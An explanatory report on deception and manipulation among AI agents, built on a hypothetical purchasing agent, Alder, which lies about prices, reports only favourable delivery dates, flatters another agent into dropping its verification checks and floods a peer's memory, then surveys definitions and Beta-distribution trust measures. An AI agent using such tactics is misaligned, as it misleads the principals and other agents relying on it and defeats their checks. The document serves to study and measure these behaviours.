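# Deception and manipulation between AI agents, and how to measure their effect on trust

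## What are agents, messages, trust and reputation in this setting?

An AI agent is a program that holds or acts on beliefs, sends messages and makes choices. People and companies use agents to schedule meetings, buy goods and hire other services, and these agents increasingly deal with one another. One agent may deceive another, which means deliberately causing it to believe something false. It may also manipulate another agent, which means deliberately steering it by bypassing its reasoning, with or without a false belief. Researchers study how deception and manipulation affect trust among agents, using simulations with simple programs and experiments with language models, the technology behind chatbots.

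A society of agents is a set of agents that interact repeatedly and form views of one another. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes societies in which agents act for different principals, the people or organisations they work for. The principals' aims only partly agree, and each agent holds information that belongs to its principal alone. Agents that all serve one company have much less reason to mislead each other.

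### Three purchasing agents

Suppose three furniture makers each use an agent to buy packaging, and the agents are called Alder, Birch and Cedar. The agents exchange reports about a carton supplier and about each other. For example, Birch may ask Cedar whether Alder's reports usually turn out right. Alder's company already buys from the supplier and gets a discount for every new customer it brings in, so Alder has an incentive to make the supplier look good.

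Alder first tells Birch that a carton costs 8 euros after the supplier's year-end rebate, but Alder's own records give the figure as 10. This is a lie in the ordinary sense, and Birch cannot expose it until the rebate arrives.

Then Birch asks how punctual the supplier is. Alder has records of ten deliveries, six on time and four late, and sends only the dates of the six on-time deliveries. Every date is correct, but Birch concludes that the supplier almost always delivers on time. A true statement that leads the receiver to a false conclusion is a misleading truth. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that selective disclosure can change what a recipient decides even when every disclosed fact is true.

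Cedar compares incoming reports with the carrier's tracking data before acting on them. To get around this check, Alder tells Cedar that it makes the best forecasts of the three agents and that such a good purchaser should not spend time repeating its colleagues' work. Cedar stops checking. If Alder's next report is accurate, Cedar acquires no false belief about the supplier, but it has still lost a safeguard. Scholars dispute where manipulation begins and how far it overlaps with deception, but here the praise affects how Cedar reasons, whereas the false price affects what Birch believes.

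### The basic terms

A belief here is what an agent takes to be true, usually with some degree of confidence. Birch might put the chance of an on-time delivery at 50 per cent before Alder's selective report and at 90 per cent after it. A message is anything one agent sends to another that can change such a belief. In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021) reduce a message to a topic and a statement about it. Their simulated agents talk only about how honest each agent is. In the simulation, an honest message conveys the sender's belief, and a lie conveys a distorted version of it.

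Honesty is the share of an agent's messages that state what the agent believes. If Alder sends ten messages and only the one about the price departs from its beliefs, its honesty is 0.9. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy, which is whether the speaker's beliefs match the facts. If the supplier had sent Alder a wrong rebate figure and Alder had passed it on in good faith, the message would have been honest but inaccurate.

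Under this definition, the selective report still counts as honest, because all six delivery dates match Alder's beliefs. The benchmark that Ren and colleagues built has the same limit by design. It counts only explicit falsehoods, so an agent can deceive by withholding information and still get a perfect honesty score.

Trust is one agent's willingness to rely on another, and it shows in what the agent believes or risks on the other's word. It runs in one direction. Birch may rely on Alder while Alder, which has never seen a report from Birch, has no reason to rely on Birch. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) lists this among the basic properties of trust. *MITRA* (2012), a model of how trust information flows between agents, separates the belief that another agent is trustworthy from the intention to rely on it and from the act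 of doing so. Birch may rate Alder as reliable but decide to be careful because the order is large, and ask a second supplier for a quote. Asking Birch for its opinion of Alder would then indicate more trust than observing what Birch did.

Reputation is how honest others take an agent to be. Alder has a reputation with Birch and another with Cedar, and the average of the two is its reputation in the group. Any of these can differ from its actual honesty. If Birch and Cedar both think Alder is honest 95 per cent of the time, but it is honest only 70 per cent of the time, Alder has an excess reputation of 25 percentage points.

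Reputation also depends on the role. In *Repage*, a system for choosing trading partners (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006), an agent rates the same partner separately as a seller and as an informant, because a firm that ships on time may still give false information about its rivals. Sabater and colleagues use "reputation" more narrowly than most simulations do, to mean what the group commonly reports about an agent. They call the receiver's own evaluation of that agent an "image". Because the two are separate, Cedar can pass on Alder's good reputation without believing it is deserved or vouching for it, so praise can circulate widely among agents that privately doubt it.

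Group opinion is the distribution of the agents' beliefs on one question, including how much they agree. The group opinion on the supplier's punctuality consists of three numbers, one for each agent.

### Why agents take each other's word

Birch listens to its colleagues because Alder has records of ten deliveries and Birch has none, although ignoring them would avoid the problem. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this as a basic motive for communication, which an agent initiates when it realises that it needs knowledge another agent can provide. Pooling the records in a shared file would help, but they belong to three companies that may not want to share them.

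Suppose Birch can check Alder's favourable report on a supplier by placing a test order that costs 200 euros, and signing with an unreliable supplier would cost it 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the report is wrong, skipping the test costs Birch 1,000 × *p* on average. Assuming that a test order always reveals a bad supplier, the test is worth its cost only when *p* is above 0.2. So Birch skips the test if it believes Alder's favourable reports are right nine times in ten, and orders it if it believes they are right only seven times in ten. But Chugh and colleagues point out that agents can sometimes verify truthfulness only after the event, as with the year-end rebate.

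Trust is harder to establish when an agent meets others whose makers it has never encountered and whose underlying models it cannot inspect. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes reputation as the institutional memory that makes such large anonymous societies workable. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents find and message one another, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) observes that protocols of this kind specify how agents communicate without settling whether they should believe what they receive.

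So agents use reputation to decide whose reports to leave unchecked, which makes a good reputation valuable to honest and dishonest agents alike. In the arithmetic above, an agent whose reputation clears the threshold can lie and still keep that reputation, because Birch no longer runs the tests that would expose the lie. Alder's flattery also gets Cedar to drop its checks, whether or not Alder's record justifies that.

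*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. The other agent becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then benefits from using that credibility to deceive. An agent that waits to deceive therefore looks exactly like an honest one for a long time.

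*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this reasoning to markets of AI agents and treats reputation as a kind of capital. Reputation has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and more of either attracts more business. An agent can preserve this capital through honest work, or liquidate it all at once by taking a share of what clients currently entrust to it and starting again from a worse position. Liquidation pays when the immediate gain exceeds the future income lost plus the cost of getting back into business. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to take, because clients entrust more to an agent with a good name. A software agent that can reappear under a new identity at little cost has more reason to liquidate, because it leaves much of the penalty behind with the old identity.

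An agent's reputation doesn't have to come from honest work. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines* notes that clever lies that are hard to debunk may build a reputation for credibility. If a lie is clumsy, the receiver discards the content and trusts the sender less. Alder's lie about the rebate is hard to debunk, at least until the end of the year. Alder could also improve its reputation through a third party, by praising Cedar until Cedar recommends Alder to Birch.

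### One belief, one pair, the whole group

Deception and manipulation can harm a single receiver's beliefs, the trust between two agents, or the group as a whole. Measuring harm at one of these levels may miss harm at another.

While Birch believes Alder's lie, it is wrong about the price by 2 euros, and its trust in Alder is intact. When the rebate arrives, Birch corrects its belief about the price, and its trust in Alder falls sharply. A researcher who measured only trust in the spring, or only the belief the following January, would find no damage.

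The flattery changes the relationship between Cedar and Alder from the start. Cedar's beliefs about the supplier may all be true, but Cedar now relies on Alder more than Alder's record warrants. Whether this harms Cedar depends on what Alder sends next.

Honest agents can spread a false belief through a group. Suppose that Alder's records give the supplier's true rate, 60 per cent on time, and that Birch and Cedar both begin with an estimate of 50. Alder's selective report moves Birch to 90. Birch passes its new estimate to Cedar in good faith, and Cedar, which no longer consults the tracking data, moves to 85. The average estimate has risen from 53 to 78 per cent, further from the truth, and two of the three agents now agree that the supplier is far more punctual than it is. Alder directly misled only Birch about punctuality. Discovering the deception could also harm the group if Birch responded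 by discounting every colleague's reports, including Cedar's accurate ones.

An average reputation can hide disagreement within the group. If Birch puts Alder's honesty at 0.9 and Cedar puts it at 0.3, Alder's average reputation is 0.6, which matches neither agent's view.

### Reading beliefs off, or inferring them

All of this assumes that an observer can find out what an agent believes. The observer can read the beliefs of rule-based agents directly, since these agents make every update by a rule the designer wrote down. In the simulation by Enßlin and colleagues, each agent stores two numbers about every agent in the game, including itself. These are roughly the numbers of honest and dishonest statements it believes that agent has made. The program uses them to compute an average honesty and an uncertainty around it, so 40 honest statements and 10 lies give nearly the same average as 4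 and 1, but with much less uncertainty. A game with three agents has nine such pairs of numbers, and an experimenter can print all nine after every message.

The experimenter can also see which messages are lies, because the program draws at random whether an agent's next message will be honest, at a rate the designer sets for each agent. The agents also store guesses about what the others believe and intend, a rudimentary theory of mind, and the experimenter can read those too. These agents are easy to inspect, but they can represent very little. With two numbers per agent, they cannot represent the belief that either Birch or Cedar is honest but not both, which would be the sensible conclusion when the two accuse each other of lying.

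A language-model agent keeps no such table. It generates messages from the text it is given, and has no labelled entry for the supplier's punctuality that researchers could look up. They can train a second program, called a probe, to detect signs of belief in the model's internal activity, but this requires access to the model and labelled examples. They mostly infer beliefs from the model's outputs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures beliefs with a choice between two opposing statements, a rating of agreement from 0 to 100, and the model's behaviour. For Birch, this would mean asking whether the supplier is punctual and how strongly Birch agrees that it is, then watching whether Birch places the order.

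A single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes, since the model may answer differently when the question is reworded. Ren and colleagues therefore ask about the same fact several times, using prompts that don't encourage lying, and conclude that the model holds a belief only if its answers are consistent.

Even if an agent's report is consistent, the agent may not base its choices on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks. The agent's choices should shift systematically with the probability it reports, and an observer who already knows that probability should learn nothing more about the truth from the choices. If Birch reports 60 per cent for every supplier but still orders mainly from those that later prove punctual, it has information that it left out of its reports.

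Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, represent a language model's belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 rather than equating it with any single answer. They infer the number from the model's responses to some prompts and test whether it predicts the responses to others. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all, but the test fits interpretationism, the philosophical view that having a belief just means acting in ways that the belief, together with some rationality, predicts well enough.

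This difficulty matters most when we accuse an agent of deception. If Alder runs on a language model, a message that gives the price as 8 euros when its records give 10 is not necessarily a lie. The model may have misread the invoice. Alder's company may also have told it that the price was 8, in which case Alder repeated a falsehood in good faith and the deceiver is a person. The effect of the flattery is easier to establish, because we can check the log to see whether Cedar queried the carrier's tracking data.

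## How does manipulating another agent differ from deceiving it?

Alder gave Birch a false price and praised Cedar until Cedar stopped checking reports. Most people would call the first deception and the second manipulation, but some researchers count the false price as manipulation too, and some count certain kinds of flattery as deception. Two experiments on "manipulation" may therefore have counted different kinds of messages.

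### Causing a false belief on purpose

Under the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that a dictionary definition, which requires only causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. It includes a white object that looks red in a certain light and a speaker who passes on an honest mistake.

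An agent deceives in this sense only if the receiver ends up with a false belief, but it can lie without that happening. If Birch ignores Alder's price, Alder has lied without deceiving anyone. A lie can even turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner makes up a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade happens to be there, so the interrogators end up with a true belief. To count deceptions, a researcher therefore needs to know what the receivers came to believe, as well as which messages in the log were lies.

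Deception also doesn't require a false statement. Alder's true but misleading statement about the six punctual deliveries is what philosophers call a palter. The deceiver doesn't have to address the victim, either. Alder could deceive Birch by sending Cedar a false report on a channel that Alder knows Birch is monitoring.

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to address someone it takes to be a person, which rules out robots. By that definition, Alder could deceive Birch but not lie to it. Researchers who study agents ignore this restriction and call a message a lie if its sender doesn't believe it.

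Some proposed amendments to the definition of deception matter more for programs than for people. Thomas Carson considers a version in which the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as it doesn't believe the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. A language model that asserts a delivery date its records neither support nor contradict is in much the same position.

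James Edwin Mahon adds that the false belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver has brought about. Convincing someone that vampires exist by writing a book that claims to prove it is deception, but giving him the same belief by operating on his brain is not. If Alder changed the price stored in Birch's memory from 10 euros to 8, Birch would hold a false belief, but on Mahon's account Alder would have tampered with Birch without deceiving it.

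Omissions are harder to classify. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception merely to let someone go on without a true belief. Critics reply that lacking a true belief differs from holding a false one, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking that it is Riga. If Alder keeps quiet about the supplier's unpaid debt and Birch has no opinion about the supplier's finances, Birch stays ignorant. The case for calling the silence deception is much stronger if Birch already thinks that the supplier is solvent and Alder keeps quiet to preserve that belief.

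### Doing without intent

Intent is hard to establish in a program, so some AI researchers define deception by its effects. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt a definition from the study of animal signals. At time *t* a sender emits a signal *Y*, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
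- The action is a rational response to the belief, under some model of limited rationality.
- The belief differs from what the sender itself believes.

In the false price example, *Y* is Alder's message that a carton costs 8 euros, *X* is Birch's belief that it does, and *A* is Birch's order. The order earns Alder's company a discount, ordering is sensible at 8 euros, and Alder's records list the price as 10 euros. All three conditions hold, and we can tell this without establishing what Alder was trying to do.

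This definition differs from the traditional one in some cases. It requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, but not to be false. If the supplier cut its price to 8 euros last week without telling Alder, the message is still deceptive under the formal conditions, although Birch now believes the truth. (Elsewhere Chen and colleagues describe deception as inducing false beliefs, which doesn't quite match these conditions.) The definition also requires the sender to gain, so it excludes lies that bring the sender nothing, which the traditional definition includes. It avoids the problem of measuring the sender's intent, but the sender's belief still has to be measured.

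The sender's gain helps distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces false content by mistake. Chen and colleagues propose three signs that a false signal is strategic: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. In the packaging example, a researcher could remove the discount for bringing in customers and ask Alder for the price again. If Alder still says 8 euros just as often, it is probably misreading the invoice. If the answer goes back to 10 euros, the discount caused the false answer.

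*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, without requiring intent or gain. A language model that keeps inventing citations is deceptive under this definition but only mistaken under Chen and colleagues' definition. Shi and colleagues describe a scale from "behavioural" deception, which includes such side effects of training, to strategic deception, which requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the receiver as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason.

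Their example is a chatbot that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The chatbot may lack good information, it may have learned to agree with users because training rewarded agreement, or it may be pursuing some aim that the user's belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in every case, so researchers who score text only for falsehood cannot tell where on the scale it belongs.

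### Four axes of manipulation

Unlike deception, manipulation has no traditional definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper is mainly about systems that influence people, but most of the difficulties it raises also apply to agents that influence each other.

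A system has an incentive to change its target if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can show this in a causal influence diagram, a graph that connects the system's decisions to the features of the world they affect and to the quantity that training maximises. If a path from a decision to that quantity runs through a feature, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For Alder, the path runs from its message through Cedar's checking and Cedar's order to the discount, so Alder has an incentive to control Cedar's checking.

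But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never act on its incentive, and a system with random settings could, with tiny probability, behave manipulatively by chance. Whoever draws the diagram must also decide which features are relevant, and the system may not divide the world into the same features as its designers do.

Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They cite a more exact definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends an action, roughly, if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility according to its own model of the world. As with beliefs, researchers can check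 this directly in a rule-based agent but have no agreed way to do so in a language model. Without an intent requirement, though, an agent that tries random messages while learning would count as a manipulator the first time one of them happened to be covert and harmful.

Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change it. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, a target that knows about the influence has been persuaded if it agrees to it and coerced if it doesn't. It is hard to say whether the target must be unaware of the system's decision procedure, its training, or the fact that a system is operating at all. Asking the target is unreliable, since the question itself can prompt people to say yes.

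One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. This comparison needs a baseline that accounts for how beliefs and preferences change without manipulation. It also needs a judgement about which changes are bad. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia, yet many people approve of the result.

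Cedar might also benefit, because if Alder's reports are accurate, Cedar saves the effort of checking them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm in such cases. Process harm occurs whenever the influence bypasses the target's reasoning, and outcome harm occurs only if the target's beliefs or behaviour change against its interests. On this view, the flattery is harmful even if every later order goes well. But the argument rests on respect for a person's autonomy, which a purchasing program may not have. The harm may fall entirely on the company that relies on Cedar to check.

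### Does the influence have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence", a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits influences that work below conscious attention. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10 per cent fatality rate.

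People often know that someone is manipulating them, as with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) raises the guilt trip as an objection to defining manipulation as covert, and suggests that covertness is still a good proxy for it. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about both the nagging and the motive. That is also a counterexample to the revised definition offered by defenders of covertness, which requires the manipulator to pretend to want something other than what it really wants.

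One account treats manipulation as trickery, which means getting someone to hold a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This covers inducing misplaced guilt as well as false beliefs, but it is harder to apply to nagging, which may not trick anyone. A rival account treats some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition combines the two by including both deception and playing on a supposed weakness of the target.

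Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that counterexamples have seriously weakened the hidden-influence account and that the trickery account also fails. Shlomo Cohen goes further and doubts that manipulation has any set of necessary and sufficient conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

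For agents, Rudinow's clause about weakness seems more useful than the secrecy criterion. Suppose Cedar has a record of Alder's discount and correctly infers that the praise is an attempt to stop it from checking. Cedar stops checking anyway, because the part of the program that decides when to check never uses that inference. The influence is no longer hidden from Cedar, so it isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence view, but it still exploits a weakness. People can also fail to act on what they know, but in a program a missing connection between two components is enough to cause this.

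### Three views of how the concepts relate

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation. Following an earlier taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues, they treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, which they define as any influence meant to change beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting information. Carroll and colleagues also place deception inside manipulation, because manipulation doesn't always involve false beliefs.

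This makes Alder's false price manipulation as well as deception. But it is unclear whether Alder got around Birch's reasoning, because Birch reasoned well from the price it was given. Ordering would have been the right decision at 8 euros a carton, and the signalling definition requires the receiver to respond rationally. Much of the dispute about whether deception is a kind of manipulation depends on whether a lie subverts the receiver's reasoning by giving it false input, or leaves that reasoning intact.

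Krstić and Saville (2019) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They argue that deception under uncertainty must manipulate the victim's response but need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning. They also hold that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning instead of interfering with it. If so, Alder may have manipulated Birch even though Birch reasoned soundly.

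Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive. Peer pressure is a good counterexample, since it can work without creating any false belief.

Cohen argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that manipulation and deception only partially overlap, so neither is a kind of the other. His earlier paper, *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), describes manipulation that causes false beliefs without being deceptive. Philosophers had traditionally counted some of these cases as deception, but Cohen excludes them by requiring deception to involve communication. Don Fallis, in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, agrees that such cases exist and thinks they are even more common than Cohen does, but he prefers to define deception in terms of evidence.

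Cases of this kind are easy to construct with agents. Suppose Birch's memory holds only the latest 100 messages, which include the carrier's notices about four late deliveries. Alder sends Birch accurate but useless stock updates until the notices drop out of its memory. Birch still has its records of the punctual deliveries in a separate file, so it concludes that the supplier is always on time. Alder has deceived Birch under the traditional definition, because it caused a false belief on purpose. But none of Alder's messages was evidence of punctuality, so this is arguably only manipulation under a definition that requires the deceiver to supply misleading evidence.

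A third view is that the two are distinct wrongs. Cohen (2016), in *Manipulation, Deception, and the Limits of Truthfulness*, holds that deception is always wrong to some extent, even if other considerations can justify it, but that manipulation is not always wrong. Some manipulation, such as putting an insecure guest at ease, is a normal part of dealing with people. Cohen's distinction is about moral weight, so an act can still be both manipulative and deceptive, and Cohen accepts that some are. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, consider the process of manipulation itself harmful. They disagree partly because Cohen's definition of manipulation includes many mild social influences that theirs may not.

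### Six cases

Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways a message can mislead, which helps in comparing the definitions. Fabrication is producing false content. Omission is failing to provide relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion is misleading with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or what the receiver will naturally infer. It includes the misleading truth in the packaging example.

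The table applies this classification and four definitions to six things Alder might do. "Bypassed reasoning" stands for the DeepMind definition of manipulation. In each case Alder acts deliberately, and the resulting order benefits its company.

| What Alder does | Mechanism | Traditional deception | Signalling account of deception | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as bypassed reasoning |
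|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain lie:** quotes 8 euros when its records say 10 | Fabrication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as deception |
| **Omission:** keeps quiet about the supplier's debts so that Birch goes on believing it solvent | Omission | Yes, though disputed if Birch is merely ignorant | Yes | Yes | Yes, as deception |
| **Misleading truth:** sends only the six punctual delivery dates | Pragmatic distortion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as deception |
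| **Flattery:** truthfully praises Cedar's forecasts so that Cedar stops checking | None | No | No | Only if Cedar misses the purpose | Yes |
| **Threat:** will stop sharing records unless Birch orders, and means it | None | No | No | No | No, if it amounts to coercion |
| **Flooding:** sends accurate updates until Birch loses the late-delivery notices | No clear place | Yes, unless deception requires misleading evidence | Yes | Only if Birch misses the purpose | Yes |

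The definitions of deception mostly agree on the first three rows, which the definitions of manipulation also include. Most of the disagreement is about flattery, threats and flooding.

Whether flattery is deceptive depends on whether the praise is true and on what Cedar infers from it. If Cedar's forecasts are mediocre, Alder is lying about Cedar to influence what Cedar does about the supplier. If the praise is true but leads Cedar to think that Alder's reports are safer than they are, it is a misleading truth. Chen and colleagues list sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, as a form of deception, but their own conditions for deception would exclude praise that the sender believes if it leaves the receiver with no belief the sender doesn't share. Shi and colleagues think that most current sycophancy is a side effect of training, but that a capable enough model might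 use it strategically.

Threats raise the question of where manipulation ends and coercion begins. Carroll and colleagues describe coercion as reducing the target's acceptable choices to one, which the target then rationally selects. Alder's threat is milder, since Birch could collect its own records at some expense. It would therefore count as manipulation on pressure accounts, but Rudinow would call it that only if Alder had picked a form of pressure that Birch was badly equipped to resist. If Alder is bluffing, the threat is also a fabrication about what Alder will do, and Birch's belief in it is false.

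Flooding doesn't clearly fit any of the three mechanisms because Alder neither says anything false nor withholds the notices, which Birch already had. The closest human parallel may be wearing someone down. Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulation can exhaust people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Birch has no such resistance, but flooding can use up its limited storage.

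Shi and colleagues also applied their classification to 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. All 50 test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three address pragmatic distortion. None of these three mechanisms covers influence that leaves the target's beliefs true, such as flattery that gets another agent to drop its checks.

### What it means to bypass a program's reasoning

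With people, "bypassing reason" suggests an influence that avoids conscious thought. A rule-based agent has no conscious thought, and every message that affects it does so through its update rule, so nothing literally bypasses the rule. Cohen's account has a similar problem. He thinks that calling an influence manipulative means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism, but a rule-based agent already is a mechanism.

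A more workable approach is to ask what the agent's reasoning is for. Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as exploiting someone's capacity to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. For Birch, responding well means holding the beliefs that the available evidence supports and ordering accordingly. An influence then exploits a weakness if it changes Birch's beliefs or ordering more than the content of the messages justifies, or in a direction that content doesn't support.

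The weakness may be in the rule an agent uses to update its estimates. Suppose Birch has records of five on-time and five late deliveries from a supplier, and estimates that 50 per cent of its deliveries are on time. Alder then sends Birch ten copies of a genuine record of one more on-time delivery. If Birch's rule treats every message as a new delivery, Birch counts 15 on-time deliveries out of 20 and raises its estimate to 75 per cent. The correct figure is 6 out of 11, or about 55 per cent. All ten messages are true, and Birch could avoid the error by comparing shipment numbers.

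The weakness may also lie in how the agent defers to others. Let Cedar's new estimate be (1 − *w*) × its own estimate + *w* × Alder's claim, where *w* is the weight Cedar gives to that claim. Cedar estimates 60 per cent from its tracking data, and Alder claims 90. With *w* at 0.2, Cedar moves to 66 per cent. If praise raises *w* to 0.7, Cedar moves to 81. The praise has added 15 points to the estimate without containing any information about the supplier. The weakness is that praise can raise *w*. Deference itself isn't a flaw, and Cedar would be right to raise *w* if Alder's past reports had proved accurate.

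The flooding exploits Birch's limited memory. Birch may reason correctly about the messages it still has, but Alder has influenced which messages it kept.

In each case a researcher can repair the suspected weakness and send the same messages again. If filtering out duplicates, fixing *w* or enlarging the memory makes the effect disappear, the effect depended on that weakness. The false price still misleads Birch after all these repairs, because Birch is processing it correctly and the error is in the message.

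The test works less well for language models. Nobody wrote down how a model weighs praise against tracking data, so there is no specification to compare its behaviour with. Retraining it to resist flattery may also change much else about it. Even with a rule-based agent, people can disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, Cedar's company may have told it to rely on colleagues because tracking data cost money, in which case Alder exploited a deliberate compromise.

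### The working definitions

From here on, deliberately causing a false belief counts as deception, whether through a false statement, an omission or a misleading truth. Manipulation includes deliberately exploiting weaknesses in another agent's reasoning or bypassing that reasoning, whether or not this creates a false belief. The false price is only deception, while true praise that stops Cedar from checking is manipulation without deception. The delivery record that Alder sends ten times is both, because it exploits a faulty rule to create a false belief.

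An agent can deceive deliberately without having a human-like mind. A rule-based agent does so if its designer gave it a strategy that works by creating false beliefs. For a language-model agent, the evidence of deliberate deception may be an instruction to mislead, or a tendency to send false messages more often when doing so benefits it.

These definitions don't settle every case. Alder's selection of six punctual deliveries is deception and may also be manipulation. A more careful agent would have remembered that Alder profits from new customers and asked about the other deliveries. Whether Birch's failure to do so is a weakness or a reasonable way to save effort depends on how much suspicion one expects of it. Many misleading truths raise the same question. Threats that the target understands and responds to sensibly fall outside both definitions, but there is no exact point at which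 pressure begins to exploit a weakness.

Experimenters also use the words in their own ways. Enßlin and colleagues, for instance, use "deceptive" and "manipulative" in their reputation simulation to label agents' whole strategies, which may mix several of the behaviours in the table.

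## How can trust among agents be measured?

Birch can estimate how honest Alder is by counting the messages that seem honest and those that seem to be lies, as the agents do in the reputation game by Enßlin and colleagues. With language-model agents, researchers have to infer trust from the agents' answers and choices, which are often inconsistent with each other.

### Counting honest messages and lies

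Let μ be the number of honest messages that Birch believes Alder has sent, and λ the number of lies. Alder's honesty, *x*, is the unknown share of its messages that are honest, between 0 and 1, and some values of *x* fit the counts better than others. If Alder were honest 90 per cent of the time, the probability of three honest messages in a row would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. At 30 per cent, it would be about 0.03.

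In general, the probability of a particular sequence of μ honest messages and λ lies is *x* to the power μ, multiplied by (1 − *x*) to the power λ. If Birch began by treating every value of *x* as equally likely, its belief about *x* is now proportional to that product. Statisticians call this a Beta distribution and write it Beta(μ + 1, λ + 1). Its mean is

(μ + 1) / (μ + λ + 2)

*Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation* (2023), a follow-up to the reputation game, uses this mean as one agent's reputation with another.

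| What Birch has counted | Belief about Alder | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that Alder lies more often than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 3 honest messages | Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 3 lies | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 8 honest messages, 2 lies | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 3% |
| 80 honest messages, 20 lies | Beta(81, 21) | 0.79 | 0.04 | Almost 0% |

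Eight honest messages out of ten give 0.75 instead of 0.8 because the formula starts Birch with one imaginary honest message and one imaginary lie. These two affect the result less as real messages accumulate.

If Birch looked only at the mean, it would trust an agent with three honest messages more than one with eight honest messages and two lies. But the agent with the longer record is less likely to be a habitual liar, at 3 per cent against 6. Suppose Birch now detects one lie from each. The mean for the agent with the shorter record drops from 0.80 to 0.67, while the other's drops only from 0.75 to 0.69, so their order reverses. For a single decision with fixed costs, such as whether to place a test order, Birch needs only the mean. The spread matters when Birch will deal with the agent again, because it determines how much the next message can change Birch's estimate.

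Birch rarely knows which messages were lies. In the reputation game, the receiver assigns each message a credibility, the probability that it is honest. Depending on how sophisticated the receiver is, it may consider the sender's reputation, how far the message departs from its own opinion, and giveaways such as "blushing", which exposes most agents in one lie out of ten. The correct new belief would be a mixture of the belief that fits an honest message and the belief that fits a lie. The agents can store only two numbers per peer, so the program replaces the mixture with the Beta distribution that loses the least information. As a result, μ and λ are usually fractions and can fall slightly below zero.

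Enßlin and colleagues describe one such case, in which an agent held the counts −0.39 and −0.92 about a propagandist that had sent it a stream of self-praise. Negative counts concentrate the distribution at both ends of the scale, so the agent believed that the propagandist was either almost completely honest or almost completely dishonest. The formula gives a mean of 0.88, which looks like solid trust because it does not show this split.

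When Alder lies and Birch believes it, the lie raises the mean μ just as an honest message would. The mean therefore measures Birch's opinion of Alder.

### Measures for a whole group

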